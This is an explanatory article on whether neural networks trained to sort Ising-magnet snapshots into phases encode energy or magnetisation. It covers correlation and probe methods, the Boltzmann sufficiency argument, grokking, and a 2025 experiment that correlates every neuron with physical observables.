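# Whether neural networks trained on physics tasks encode energy and other physical quantities

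## The Ising model, neurons and correlation

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which are tuned during training until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Physicists train these networks on physics problems, for example to predict the path of a planet or to classify pictures of the atomic spins inside a magnet as ordered or disordered. In the magnet task, the system's energy is neither given to the network nor part of its output. Yet researchers sometimes find that a trained network's internal values rise and fall with the energy. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) report a close match of this kind in *Grokking vs. Learning*, for a network that classifies pictures of a model magnet.

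Working out what such a match establishes is part of interpretability, the study of how to translate a network's inner workings into terms people understand. Physics tasks are a good test of interpretability because a known formula gives the true value of each quantity, which a researcher can compare with the network's activity case by case. For most other subjects, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic, the researcher can compare the activity only with human judgements.

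*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verifying an interpretation from discovering one. Looking for energy inside a network is verification, because the researcher chooses the concept in advance. The comparison would therefore miss an unnamed quantity that the network relied on.

### Neurons and pre-activations

The basic component of a network is the neuron, which performs two operations in turn. As *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) sets them out, the neuron first multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias:

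$$z = w \cdot h + b$$

Here h is the list of incoming numbers, w the list of weights, b the bias and z the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron applies an activation function to z and passes on the result, called its activation. Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and each layer takes the activations of the previous layer as its input. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Training changes the weights and biases but not the activation function.

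The most popular activation function in deep networks is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of layers would only compute a single weighted sum.

ReLU also destroys information, which is a good reason to compare a neuron with energy before applying ReLU. Suppose five snapshots of a magnet have evenly spaced energies, and a neuron's pre-activations for them are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. These track the energy exactly, but ReLU turns them into 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, so three different energies now look the same. If all of a neuron's pre-activations were below zero, it would output only zeros, however closely the pre-activations followed the energy. Manning-Coe and colleagues therefore use pre-activations. The drawback is that the next layer receives only the values after ReLU,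 so a perfect match in the pre-activation can include distinctions that the neuron never passes on.

### The Ising model

Wilhelm Lenz proposed the Ising model of a magnet in 1920, and his student Ernst Ising solved it in one dimension, according to *A model project for reproducible papers* (2014). Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional version in 1944. According to *The importance of the Ising model* (2012), physicists have more exact results for this model without an outside magnetic field than for any other system in statistical mechanics. These results make the model unusually useful for checking what a network has computed.

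Each site of a square grid carries a spin σ, which is either +1 (up) or −1 (down). A snapshot gives the value of every spin, so it can be treated as a black-and-white image. An observable is any physical quantity computable from the state of the system, which here is the snapshot. The examples below use a 16 by 16 grid with periodic edges, meaning that the right-hand column neighbours the left-hand column and the top row neighbours the bottom row. Every spin therefore has four neighbours, and the grid has 256 × 4 / 2 = 512 neighbouring pairs.

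The energy is minus the sum, over neighbouring pairs, of the product of their spins:

$$E = -\sum_{\langle i,j \rangle} \sigma_i \sigma_j$$

A pair of like spins contributes −1 to the energy E, and a pair of unlike spins contributes +1. If u of the 512 pairs are unlike, E = −512 + 2u, so the energy is in effect a count of the borders between up and down spins. The magnetisation M is the sum of all the spins, and the absolute magnetisation |M| is its size regardless of sign. If a snapshot is viewed as an image, M measures its brightness and E measures the total length of the edges between light and dark. Reversing every spin changes the sign of M but leaves E and |M| unchanged.

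Temperature enters through the Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each snapshot:

$$p = \frac{e^{-E/T}}{Z(T)}$$

Z(T) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and T is the temperature in units that set the strength of the interaction to one. Any single low-energy snapshot is more probable than any single high-energy one, but there are far more high-energy snapshots. Flipping one spin in the snapshot with all spins up turns four like pairs into unlike pairs and raises E by 8. At T = 1, this makes the snapshot about 3,000 times less probable, and even the 256 possible snapshots with one flipped spin are together less than a tenth as probable as the all-up snapshot. At T = 2.27, each is only 34 times less probable than the all-up snapshot, so their number outweighs their higher energy and together they are about 7.5 times as probable.

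On an infinite grid this competition produces two phases. Below the critical temperature lies the ordered phase, in which most spins point the same way. Above it lies the disordered phase, in which up and down cancel. Onsager's solution fixes the boundary exactly:

$$T_c = \frac{2}{\ln(1+\sqrt{2})} \approx 2.269$$

The average magnetisation per spin in the ordered phase also has an exact formula, $(1 - \sinh^{-4}(2/T))^{1/8}$, which Onsager announced in 1949 and C. N. Yang proved in 1952. It gives 0.91 at T = 2, 0.78 at T = 2.2 and 0.61 at T = 2.26, then drops to zero at the critical temperature.

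Only an infinite grid has a transition that sharp. Salas (2000) points out in *Exact Finite-Size-Scaling Corrections to the Critical Two-Dimensional Ising Model…* that on a finite grid every thermodynamic average varies smoothly with temperature. With 256 spins, the change between phases is therefore gradual around the critical temperature. Strictly, the phase is also a property of the temperature rather than of a single snapshot, and Manning-Coe and colleagues label each snapshot as ordered or disordered according to the temperature of the simulation that produced it.

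### Four snapshots

Energy and magnetisation usually agree about which phase a snapshot belongs to. Four cases on the 16 by 16 grid show where they part.

| Snapshot | Unlike pairs | E | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spins up | 0 | −512 | 256 |
| Random spins | about 256 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Checkerboard | 512 | +512 | 0 |
| Two stripes, half up and half down | 32 | −448 | 0 |

For random spins, M typically differs from zero by about 16, the square root of the number of spins, and E by about 23, the square root of the number of pairs. The checkerboard has the highest energy possible. At the critical temperature it is less probable than the all-up snapshot by a factor of about 10 to the power 196, so no simulation at that temperature will produce it. It still illustrates that snapshots with zero magnetisation can have very different energies.

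In the more important striped configuration, eight adjacent columns point up and the other eight point down. Because the edges wrap around, the two halves meet along two borders, each 16 spins long. This gives 32 unlike pairs, so E = −512 + 64 = −448. The up and down spins cancel, so M = 0.

The stripes' energy of −448 can be compared with the average energy at the phase transition to see which phase it suggests. *Dependence of critical parameters of 2D Ising model on lattice size* (Kryzhanovsky, Malsagov and Karandashev, 2020) restates Onsager's result that the average at the critical point of an infinite grid is −√2, or about −1.41, per spin. For 256 spins that comes to −362, which Salas's correction for a finite grid with periodic edges lowers to about −372. Average energy rises with temperature, so the stripes' energy, well below either figure, suggests the ordered phase. It is almost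 exactly the average that Onsager's formula gives for 256 spins at T = 2, about −447. However, the stripes' magnetisation suggests the disordered phase, since M = 0 is expected far above the critical temperature. The energy is also not quite decisive for a single picture. By Salas's formula for the specific heat, individual snapshots at the critical temperature scatter around the average by about 44, so an energy of −448 would be low there but not very unusual.

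Stripes often form under Glauber dynamics, a common simulation method in which the computer picks one spin at a time and flips it with a probability that depends on how the flip would change the energy. At zero temperature it never makes a flip that raises the energy. A spin on a straight border has three like neighbours and one unlike, so flipping it would raise E by 4. *Freezing in stripe states for kinetic Ising models* (2018) notes that straight stripes more than one spin wide therefore cannot change. Spirin, Krapivsky and Redner found in *Freezing in Ising Ferromagnets* that about a third of zero-temperature runs starting from zero magnetisation end in frozen stripes, and that similar states last very long at low temperatures above zero. A researcher who stops such simulations early will collect some snapshots with low energy but without strong magnetisation, which can be used to test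 which of the two quantities a network encodes.

### Correlation, probes and conserved quantities

The usual measure of how closely a neuron follows an observable is the Pearson correlation coefficient. For pre-activations $z_i$ and energies $E_i$ over a set of snapshots, with bars for averages, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)(E_i - \bar E)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)^2 \, \sum_i (E_i - \bar E)^2}}$$

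The coefficient r ranges from −1 to 1. It equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and −1 when they lie on a falling one. The line's steepness and intercept don't affect r, so a neuron that computes 0.001E + 7 has the same r as one that computes E. The sign matters little because a negative weight in the next layer can reverse it, and researchers often report only the absolute value of r. In the ReLU example, r is 1 for the five pre-activations and 0.88 after ReLU is applied.

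Pearson correlation measures only linear relations. For three snapshots with M equal to −256, 0 and 256, the correlation between M and |M| is exactly zero, although M determines |M|. A neuron that computed |M| would look unrelated to magnetisation if researchers tested it only against M, so M and |M| need separate tests. The correlation also depends on which snapshots are included. For an all-up snapshot, an all-down snapshot and an idealised random snapshot with E = M = 0, the correlation between energy and |M| is −1. Adding the stripes weakens it to −0.67.

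A quantity may also be spread over several neurons, none of which follows it closely. Rescale E and M so that both vary by the same amount, and suppose they are uncorrelated. If one neuron computes E + M and another E − M, each has a correlation of only 0.71 with the energy, yet their sum gives the energy exactly. To catch such cases researchers fit a linear probe, a linear regression from the activity of a whole layer to the observable:

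$$\hat{E} = a \cdot h + c$$

Here h lists the layer's values for one snapshot. The researcher chooses the numbers a and c afterwards, without changing the network, to make the predictions $\hat E$ as close as possible to the true energies.

The standard score for a probe is R², which compares its squared errors with those of a guesser who always answers with the average:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (E_i - \hat E_i)^2}{\sum_i (E_i - \bar E)^2}$$

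A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average energy scores 0. The score means little on the snapshots used for the fit. A probe on 100 neurons has 101 adjustable numbers, which is generally enough to fit 101 snapshots perfectly, even with randomly shuffled energies. Researchers therefore compute held-out R², the score on snapshots not used in the fit. A bad probe can score below 0 on these. When held-out R² is high, the energy is decodable from that layer.

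In physics tasks that involve the motion of an undisturbed system, energy is also conserved. Wetzel and colleagues define a conserved quantity as a property Q of a system that stays constant over time in all its states, dQ/dt = 0, and their examples include energy, momentum and electric charge. As a planet on an elliptical orbit approaches its star, it speeds up, and its kinetic energy grows by exactly as much as its gravitational energy falls, so the total stays constant as long as nothing outside disturbs the pair. The Ising energy in a Glauber simulation is not conserved, because each accepted flip can exchange energy with surroundings at temperature T. Since the total energy is constant along a single undisturbed orbit, its correlation with any neuron is undefined there, and a researcher has to compare many orbits with different energies.

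## Why a network that sorts magnetic phases would compute magnetisation or energy

A network that sorts snapshots into phases receives only the spins and, during training, the correct labels. It is more likely to compute an observable if its neurons can easily calculate it from the spins and if it is informative about the phase. Magnetisation is easier to calculate than energy, but energy is more informative at thermal equilibrium, meaning once a simulation has run long enough for its snapshots to follow the Boltzmann distribution.

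### Magnetisation from a single neuron

The magnetisation M is the sum of the spins, so one neuron with equal weights computes it exactly. With N spins, weights of 1/N and zero bias, the neuron's pre-activation is m = M/N, the magnetisation per spin, which lies between −1 and 1. The phase depends on the size of m, not its sign. Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute |m|, because |m| = ReLU(m) + ReLU(−m).

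Carrasquilla and Melko (2016), in *Machine learning phases of matter*, gave an early demonstration that networks can sort Ising snapshots. Their network had one hidden layer of 100 neurons with a sigmoid activation function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. It classified 94% of new snapshots correctly on a 10 by 10 grid and up to 99% on a 40 by 40 grid. To explain this success they wrote down a toy model with only three hidden neurons, whose weights they chose by hand. Each neuron outputs 1 if its pre-activation is positive and 0 otherwise. The three pre-activations are

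$$z_1 = \frac{m-\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{-m-\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad z_3 = \frac{m+\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

Here ε, the model's only free parameter, is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the three outputs are h₁, h₂ and h₃, the "ordered" neuron in the last layer computes 2h₁ + h₂ − h₃ and the "disordered" neuron computes −2h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃. The neuron with the positive value gives the network's answer.

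| Snapshot | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Ordered | Disordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly up (m > ε) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Mostly down (m < −ε) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Mixed (m between −ε and ε) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

A hand-built model shows only that a network can use magnetisation to sort the phases. Carrasquilla and Melko therefore trained a network with three sigmoid neurons on a 30 by 30 grid, starting from random weights. After training, all three pre-activations were approximately linear functions of the magnetisation m, as in the hand-built model. Their larger network, trained on the square grid, placed the transition of a triangular grid at a temperature of 3.636, close to the exact value of 3.641. This result fits well with the network using magnetisation, which can be computed without knowing which spins are neighbours.

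In *Explaining the Machine Learning Solution of the Ising Model*, Alamino (2024) reduced the network further, to a single neuron with no hidden layer. He started every simulation with all spins up, so the ordered snapshots nearly always had positive magnetisation. He trained the neuron on a 20 by 20 grid only at temperatures below 1 and above 4, yet it located the transition at 2.260 ± 0.056. Its weighted sum of the spins followed m almost perfectly. If ordered snapshots can have either sign of magnetisation, one neuron is not enough, because they lie on both sides of the disordered ones and a single threshold cannot separate the two groups. Two hidden neurons, one for each sign, are sufficient.

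Magnetisation also stands out in the snapshots without a sorting task. In *Discovering Phases, Phase Transitions and Crossovers through Unsupervised Machine Learning*, Hu, Singh and Scalettar (2017) applied principal component analysis to 400,000 unlabelled Ising snapshots at 40 temperatures between 2.0 and 2.8. This method finds the weighted sum of the inputs that varies most across a data set. The best weights were almost equal at every site, so the first component was the magnetisation. Its variance was more than ten times that of the next component, whose weights resembled a pattern with a single border between up and down regions. They also trained a network to compress each snapshot into one neuron and reconstruct it. Above a temperature of about 2.3, the neuron's average value was nearly constant. Below it, the values split into two branches, one for each direction of the spins.

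The same work shows that a linear method can miss quantities that depend nonlinearly on the raw data. In a related model, each site can be −1, 0 or +1, and the energy depends only on the squares of these values. Hu and colleagues found no dominant component when they applied principal component analysis to the raw values, but they found one when they used the squares. The Ising energy consists of products of spins, so a linear method has the same difficulty with it.

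### Energy from products of spins

Reversing every spin changes the sign of any weighted sum of spins but leaves the energy and |M| unchanged. In a data set that contains each snapshot as often as its reversed copy, the contributions of each pair to the correlation therefore cancel, and any weighted sum has exactly zero correlation with both quantities. This includes the pre-activation of every first-layer neuron, which is a weighted sum of spins plus a constant. A close linear match with either quantity can arise only after at least one activation function.

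For two neighbouring spins, ReLU is enough. The difference s₁ − s₂ is zero if they are alike and ±2 if they are not, so the energy of the pair is

$$-s_1 s_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s_1 - s_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(s_2 - s_1) - 1$$

A convolutional network can do this for a whole grid with periodic edges using only two filters, which are small sets of weights that its first layer applies at every position. Each row forms a loop, so it has as many changes from up to down as from down to up. ReLU(s₁ − s₂) equals 2 at each change from up to down and 0 elsewhere, so its sum over a row is the number of unlike pairs in that row. A second filter does the same for the columns. If H and V are the two filters' totals over the grid, the energy of the 16 by 16 grid is E = −512 + 2(H + V).

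Many networks use filters that cover a block of 2 by 2 spins. Let s₁ and s₄ lie on one diagonal of the block, and s₂ and s₃ on the other. The block contains four neighbouring pairs, and its energy factorises:

$$e = -(s_1s_2 + s_1s_3 + s_4s_2 + s_4s_3) = -(s_1+s_4)(s_2+s_3)$$

Each bracket is −2, 0 or 2, so e can only be −4, 0 or +4. Every neighbouring pair belongs to two overlapping blocks, so the sum of e over all block positions is 2E.

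The product of the two brackets looks like something a ReLU network could only approximate. With so few possible values, however, it can be exact. Let t be the sum of all four spins and d the difference between the diagonals, d = s₁ + s₄ − s₂ − s₃. Then

$$e = \lvert d \rvert - \lvert t \rvert = \mathrm{ReLU}(d) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-d) - \mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$$

The 16 possible blocks fall into four kinds, which confirm the formula.

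| Block | Number of patterns | Size of t | Size of d | Energy e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | 2 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| One odd spin | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Split into two rows or two columns | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checkerboard | 2 | 0 | 4 | +4 |

Four filters are therefore enough to compute the exact block energy. A network that has only the two filters for t can compute |s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄|, the size of the local magnetisation. This is an imperfect substitute for the energy because it differs between a block with one odd spin and a split block, which both have zero energy, and has the same value for a split block and a checkerboard, which have different energies. If all 16 patterns are equally likely, its correlation with the block energy is −0.76. When both quantities are summed over a whole grid of random spins, the correlation strengthens to −0.85. It is still imperfect because the summed magnetisation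 sizes also depend on products of diagonal neighbours and products of all four spins in a block. The match should be closer still in a data set that covers many temperatures, because cooling makes diagonal neighbours agree more often, as it does adjacent ones. A neuron that follows the energy closely may therefore only be averaging the size of the local magnetisation.

### What striped snapshots did to trained networks

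Suchsland and Wessel (2018), in *Parameter diagnostics of phases and phase transition learning by neural networks*, examined the weights of small trained networks to see which of these solutions they had learned. The first network had four hidden sigmoid neurons and was trained on 50,000 snapshots of a 32 by 32 grid. The algorithm that generated the snapshots flips whole clusters of spins at once, so the low-temperature snapshots were all strongly magnetised. The network reached 98% accuracy, and each neuron's pre-activation was nearly linear in m. One neuron was active for mostly-down snapshots and two for mostly-up snapshots. The fourth was active for disordered or mostly-down snapshots and supported the "disordered" answer.

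The weights looked like noise, with only a slight lean towards positive or negative values in the three neurons that supported the "ordered" answer. This lean is enough because it adds up over 1,024 spins, while the noise largely cancels. The last layer also compensated for having only one mostly-down neuron but two mostly-up ones. The mostly-down neuron had to outweigh the fourth neuron alone, and its output weights were about twice as large as the fourth neuron's, whereas the two mostly-up neurons acted together. The arrangement is a less tidy version of the 2016 toy model.

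Suchsland and Wessel then switched to an algorithm that flips one spin at a time, which left some low-temperature snapshots with two large, opposite domains. The first network misclassified all of these. A new four-neuron network, trained on data that included such snapshots, classified about half of them correctly and reached 96% accuracy overall. With 16 hidden neurons and more two-domain snapshots in the training data, the accuracy was 97%. Each neuron's weights now contained a horizontal and a vertical stripe that crossed, so a neuron was active when a single domain covered that part of the grid.

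The pre-activations of these 16 neurons no longer followed m, except in strongly magnetised snapshots. Suchsland and Wessel saw traces of a linear relation with the energy instead, and concluded that the network combined energy and magnetisation. These traces are weak evidence, because in first-layer neurons any relation with energy among a set of snapshots is matched by one of opposite slope among the same snapshots with their spins reversed. The two cancel in the overall correlation. If the network did estimate the energy, it must have done so by combining the neurons' outputs after the activation functions.

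Their convolutional network provides better evidence. It had eight 2 by 2 filters with ReLU, followed by a layer of 16 neurons, and it reached 99% accuracy on the data with stripes. Its few errors were close to the critical temperature. Some filters had four weights of the same sign and so averaged the local spins. Most of the others took differences across the block and were active at borders between domains, like the edge detectors described above. Suchsland and Wessel traced one neuron in the next layer that supported the "ordered" answer. It had fairly uniform negative weights on the border filters and positive weights on the averaging filters, so it subtracted an estimate of the total border length, which is the energy up to a constant, and added local magnetisation. When they plotted the network's answers against energy and magnetisation, the boundary between the two answers was a line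 of constant energy, about 1.4 per spin in magnitude, compared with Onsager's average of −1.41 at the critical point.

### Why energy is the best guide at equilibrium

That an energy threshold should appear is a consequence of the Boltzmann distribution. Suppose a training set contains a share w(T) of snapshots from each temperature T, and the label is "ordered" if T is below the critical temperature. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given snapshot σ has this label is

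$$P(\text{ordered} \mid \sigma) = \frac{\sum_{T<T_c} w(T)\, e^{-E/T}/Z(T)}{\sum_{\text{all } T} w(T)\, e^{-E/T}/Z(T)}$$

The right-hand side depends on the snapshot only through its energy E. E is therefore a sufficient statistic, meaning that once E is known, no other property of the snapshot gives further information about the temperature. The label depends only on the temperature, so the best possible guess of the phase is a function of E alone.

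The guess also moves in one direction. The odds of "ordered" against "disordered" are the ratio of two sums, one over the cold temperatures and one over the hot ones. Differentiating the logarithm of this ratio gives

$$\frac{d}{dE} \ln \frac{P(\text{ordered} \mid \sigma)}{P(\text{disordered} \mid \sigma)} = \left\langle \frac{1}{T} \right\rangle_{\text{hot}} - \left\langle \frac{1}{T} \right\rangle_{\text{cold}}$$

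The brackets are averages over the hot and the cold temperatures, weighted by how probable each temperature is for that snapshot. Every cold temperature has a larger 1/T than every hot one, so the right-hand side is always negative and the odds fall as the energy rises. With only two temperatures, 2 and 2.5, the slope is −0.1 everywhere, and each additional unlike pair multiplies the odds by 0.82. With more temperatures, the slope varies with the energy. A sigmoid output neuron that gives the correct probability must have these log-odds as its pre-activation. In the two-temperature case, its pre-activation has a correlation of exactly −1 with the energy, although the training labels don't include energy.

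Once the energy is known, magnetisation adds no evidence about the phase. The striped snapshot of the 16 by 16 grid has E = −448 and M = 0. A snapshot in which all spins point up except for eight isolated ones also has E = −448, because each isolated spin raises the energy by 8, but its magnetisation is 240. The two snapshots are equally probable at any given temperature, so neither is better evidence for the ordered phase. Magnetisation is still a good guide in practice because low energy and strong magnetisation nearly always occur together. Only 32 snapshots have two straight stripes of equal width, while more than 10¹⁴ have eight isolated spins.

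Arnold and Schäfer made this argument in a general form in *Replacing neural networks by optimal analytical predictors* (2022). They derived the best possible output for three common methods of detecting phase transitions, and proved that for Boltzmann-distributed snapshots, this output and the lowest achievable error stay the same if the input is the energy instead of the spins. Using the energy reduces the number of possible inputs for a 16 by 16 grid from 2²⁵⁶ to 255.

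Real networks need not reach this optimum, and Arnold and Schäfer showed that they are sometimes more useful when they don't. In one case the training data came only from the two ends of the temperature range, 0.05 and 10. The optimal classifier then essentially checks whether a snapshot has the lowest possible energy. Its average output changes fastest at a temperature that moves towards zero as the grid grows, so it misses the critical temperature. Small networks, or networks whose training stops early, can give the correct critical temperature, but they stop doing so as their size or training time increases. Alamino's single neuron, trained far from the transition on both sides, is a restricted model of this kind and could not have computed the energy.

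The argument also concerns only the network's output. Wetzel and colleagues distinguish functional interpretation, which describes how a model's output relates to its input, from mechanistic interpretation, which explains the operations in between. If a network's answers are nearly optimal, its output must nearly follow a decreasing function of energy. The argument doesn't show whether any single hidden neuron follows the energy, since the last layer could combine many neurons that each match it poorly.

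This limits what we can learn from another test by Suchsland and Wessel. For each of many guessed transition temperatures, they trained a convolutional network to tell snapshots above that temperature from those below it. They then compared the network's accuracy with that of two simple rules, a threshold on E and a threshold on |M|. Without striped snapshots, the network's accuracy closely followed that of the energy rule. Above the critical temperature, the energy rule was also more accurate than the magnetisation rule, because |M| changes little with temperature there. Suchsland and Wessel took this as a sign that the network had learned the energy. But at equilibrium a threshold on energy is the best possible rule, so any network close to the optimum would produce the same curve, whatever it computed internally.

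Wetzel and Scherzer (2017), in *Machine Learning of Explicit Order Parameters*, limited which spins the network could combine. Its first part processed small patches of a 28 by 28 grid separately, and a second part received only the average over all patches. With patches of a single spin, the pre-activation of the output neuron followed |M| almost perfectly and did not follow the energy. With patches of two neighbouring spins, it followed the average product of neighbours, which is the energy per spin up to sign and scale, and no longer followed |M|. On a standard measure of error, where random guessing scores 0.69, the single-spin network scored 0.19 on new snapshots and the two-spin network about 0.0000001. The two-spin result is more informative, because that network could have computed either quantity and learned the energy. The single-spin network could not have computed energy at all.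 For networks without such restrictions, the quantity learned is less predictable, and *Randomized-gauge test for machine learning of Ising model order parameter* (2021) presents a way to check for the order parameter.

### The textbook role of magnetisation

Textbooks nevertheless identify the phase by the magnetisation. This is consistent with the argument for energy, because on an infinite grid either quantity determines the phase. The energy per spin of an infinite equilibrium snapshot has no scatter and rises steadily with temperature, so it determines the temperature and therefore the phase. Above the transition, the magnetisation is zero at every temperature, so it determines the phase but not the temperature.

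Physicists prefer magnetisation because it marks the breaking of a symmetry. The formula for the energy treats up and down alike, but below the transition most spins point the same way. Magnetisation also has a critical value of zero, whereas the dividing value for energy on the square grid is −√2 per spin, a number with no obvious significance that someone would have to know or a network would have to learn from examples. On a finite grid both quantities scatter and neither sorts the phases perfectly, but energy sorts them more accurately.

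### When the simulation has not reached equilibrium

This argument assumes that snapshots follow the Boltzmann formula. If a simulation stops before reaching equilibrium, the probability of a snapshot also depends on the starting state, the running time and the rule for flipping spins. Two snapshots with equal energy may then point to different temperatures. For example, Glauber runs at low temperature can freeze into stripes, so in a data set that includes such runs, a striped pattern is strong evidence of a low temperature, beyond what its energy indicates.

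Energy alone can be misleading. If a run at T = 1 ends in two equal stripes, a rule based on energy would put its temperature at about 2 or higher, and a rule based on |M| would get the phase wrong. Suchsland and Wessel saw this effect when they repeated their comparison with striped snapshots included. For low guessed temperatures, both rules performed worse than the network, which could recognise the stripes and so used more than either quantity alone.

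Unequilibrated snapshots might also account for part of the gap that Wetzel and Scherzer found. They trained only on temperatures below 1.6 and above 2.9. At equilibrium, the average magnetisation per spin is at least 0.98 in the first group and far smaller in the second, so |M| should separate the groups almost without error. The single-spin network's error was 0.19, which is too large for a well-trained network on equilibrium snapshots. Stripes among the cold snapshots would produce such an error, but so would poor training. The question of whether the snapshots had reached equilibrium also arises for the energy-like neurons that Manning-Coe and colleagues reported in 2025, because energy is guaranteed to be the best guide only at equilibrium.

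## Correlating every neuron with energy: the 2025 Ising experiment

Manning-Coe and colleagues stopped their simulations while some snapshots were still out of equilibrium, so that energy and magnetisation would sometimes indicate different phases. A network classifying the phases would then benefit from computing the energy. After training, they correlated every hidden neuron with the energy E, the magnetisation M and its absolute value |M|. The equilibrium argument implies that a good classifier's output will follow the energy, but it implies nothing about individual hidden neurons.

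### The snapshots

Each simulation started from random spins on a 16 by 16 grid and followed Glauber dynamics, in which a chosen spin flips with probability

$$p_{\text{flip}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta E/T}}$$

where ΔE is the change in energy that the flip would cause. At T = 1.27, a spin on a straight border between two stripes, where ΔE = 4, flips with a probability of about 4%. Stripes at that temperature are therefore not frozen, but they disappear slowly.

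The team ran 1,000 simulations at each of 50 temperatures, from one unit below the critical temperature to one unit above it (about 1.27 to 3.27). Each simulation ran for a fixed number of steps, much larger than the number of spins. Most runs reached equilibrium, but a few snapshots still had stripes. The team trained the network on 300 snapshots and tested it on 1,000 others.

Manning-Coe and colleagues say they made this choice because magnetisation completely characterises snapshots at equilibrium, which would make the task almost trivial. That holds for an infinite grid. On a grid of 256 spins, energy is the better guide even at equilibrium, so the stripes increased an advantage that energy already had. In slides from March 2025, co-author Edward Hirst describes the data as biased so that magnetisation does not correlate well with the phase. The experiment can therefore show that a network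 finds the energy on data where energy is the better guide, but not that networks generally find energy rather than magnetisation.

Networks trained on other data can learn magnetisation instead. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (2026) describes a network trained to sort snapshots from a quantum simulator, a laboratory system of controllable quantum particles. The network has separate branches, each of which can compute only certain products of nearby spins. After training on the Ising data, only the single-site branch remained active, and that branch can compute only magnetisation.

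Manning-Coe and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the 2025 training snapshots come from temperatures so close to the transition that their phase cannot be determined from any physical quantity. A classifier that guessed on these and got the rest right would be 95% accurate, about the same as the trained network on the test snapshots. A threshold on energy would do about as well at equilibrium. At the critical temperature, the energies of single snapshots scatter by about 44, while the average energy rises by about 380 per unit of temperature. For temperatures spread evenly over a range of two units, a threshold at the critical energy would therefore misclassify roughly 5% of snapshots. The network was thus close to the best possible accuracy, and its output must have followed the energy closely, at least near the dividing line between the phases.

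### The network

The network had two convolutional layers, with two filters in the first and four in the second. Next came a fully connected layer of 100 neurons, each receiving every output of the second convolutional layer, and then two output neurons. All hidden layers used ReLU. Both convolutional layers had a stride of 2 (each filter moved two sites at a time), so the first reduced the 16 by 16 grid to 8 by 8 and the second reduced it to 4 by 4.

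The paper's list of settings gives the filter size as 2 by 2, but its total of 6,798 parameters instead fits 3 by 3 filters with a margin of one extra site around the grid.

| Layer | Parameters with 2 by 2 filters | Parameters with 3 by 3 filters |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 10 | 20 |
| Second convolutional | 36 | 76 |
| Fully connected | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| Output | 202 | 202 |
| Total | 6,748 | 6,798 |

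With either size, the network had more than 20 parameters for every training snapshot, more than enough to memorise the labels. It also could not use the exact two-filter recipe for the energy, which requires applying the filters at every site, because its stride of 2 skipped three quarters of the positions.

### Grokking and the size of the initial weights

The experiment's main purpose was to compare two ways of training. In steady learning, accuracy on the training data and on new data improve together. In grokking, the network does badly on new data until long after it has fitted the training data, and only then improves. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, reported this pattern for small data sets generated by simple rules. Some networks went from chance level to perfect accuracy on new examples long after fitting the training examples.

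Manning-Coe and colleagues defined grokking numerically. They counted the epochs (passes through the training data) until the network came within 5% of its best training accuracy, and then the further epochs until it came within 5% of its best test accuracy. A run counted as grokking if the second period was longer than the first.

To switch between the two kinds of training, the researchers multiplied all the initial weights by a constant. A multiplier of 10 typically produced grokking, and 0.1 typically produced steady learning. The other settings stayed the same, including 100,000 epochs of training and a weight decay of 0.1, which shrinks all weights slightly at every update. The network processed all 300 training snapshots at once, so each epoch was a single update.

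Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, introduced this way of inducing grokking, along with an explanation. When the weights are large, many settings fit the training data but few of them work on new data. A network that starts there quickly finds a setting that merely fits. The training error then hardly changes from one update to the next, so only weight decay still moves the weights. If the overall size of the weights starts at $w_0$ and the settings that generalise have a size of about $w_c$, weight decay of strength γ takes a time of about

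$$t \approx \frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\gamma}$$

to shrink the weights far enough. Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay. In a test with small networks that learned to imitate another network, Liu and colleagues found that the time needed to generalise was inversely proportional to the weight decay, whereas the time needed to fit the training data did not depend on it.

Researchers still dispute whether large weights are the general cause of grokking. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) describes an emerging consensus, based only on observation, that there is a critical weight size, and reviews several results against it. For example, *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grokked addition and subtraction without weight decay, while their weights kept growing. In the Ising experiment, however, the multiplier controlled whether networks grokked.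 At high multipliers, nine of the ten random seeds, which fix choices such as the initial weights, produced networks that grokked.

### The measurement

The procedure for finding energy in the trained network is simple:

1. Run the 1,000 test snapshots through the network and record every hidden neuron's pre-activation for each one.
2. Compute E, M and |M| for the same snapshots from their spins.
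3. For each neuron, calculate the Pearson correlation between its 1,000 pre-activations and each of the three observables.
4. Repeat this for every seed and for both kinds of training, and compare the results layer by layer.

If each filter at each position counts as one neuron, the layers have 128, 64 and 100 neurons, so one trained network yields 292 × 3 = 876 correlations. Unlike training a linear probe, computing these correlations doesn't require fitting extra parameters, which could produce a match by overfitting.

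### Results by layer

Manning-Coe and colleagues found no sign of the energy E or the absolute magnetization |M| in the first convolutional layer. Correlations with both appeared in the second. In the fully connected layer, the absolute correlation was about 0.99 with the energy and about 0.9 with |M|. With steady learning, almost all neurons in this layer were close to perfectly correlated or anticorrelated with the energy in every seed.

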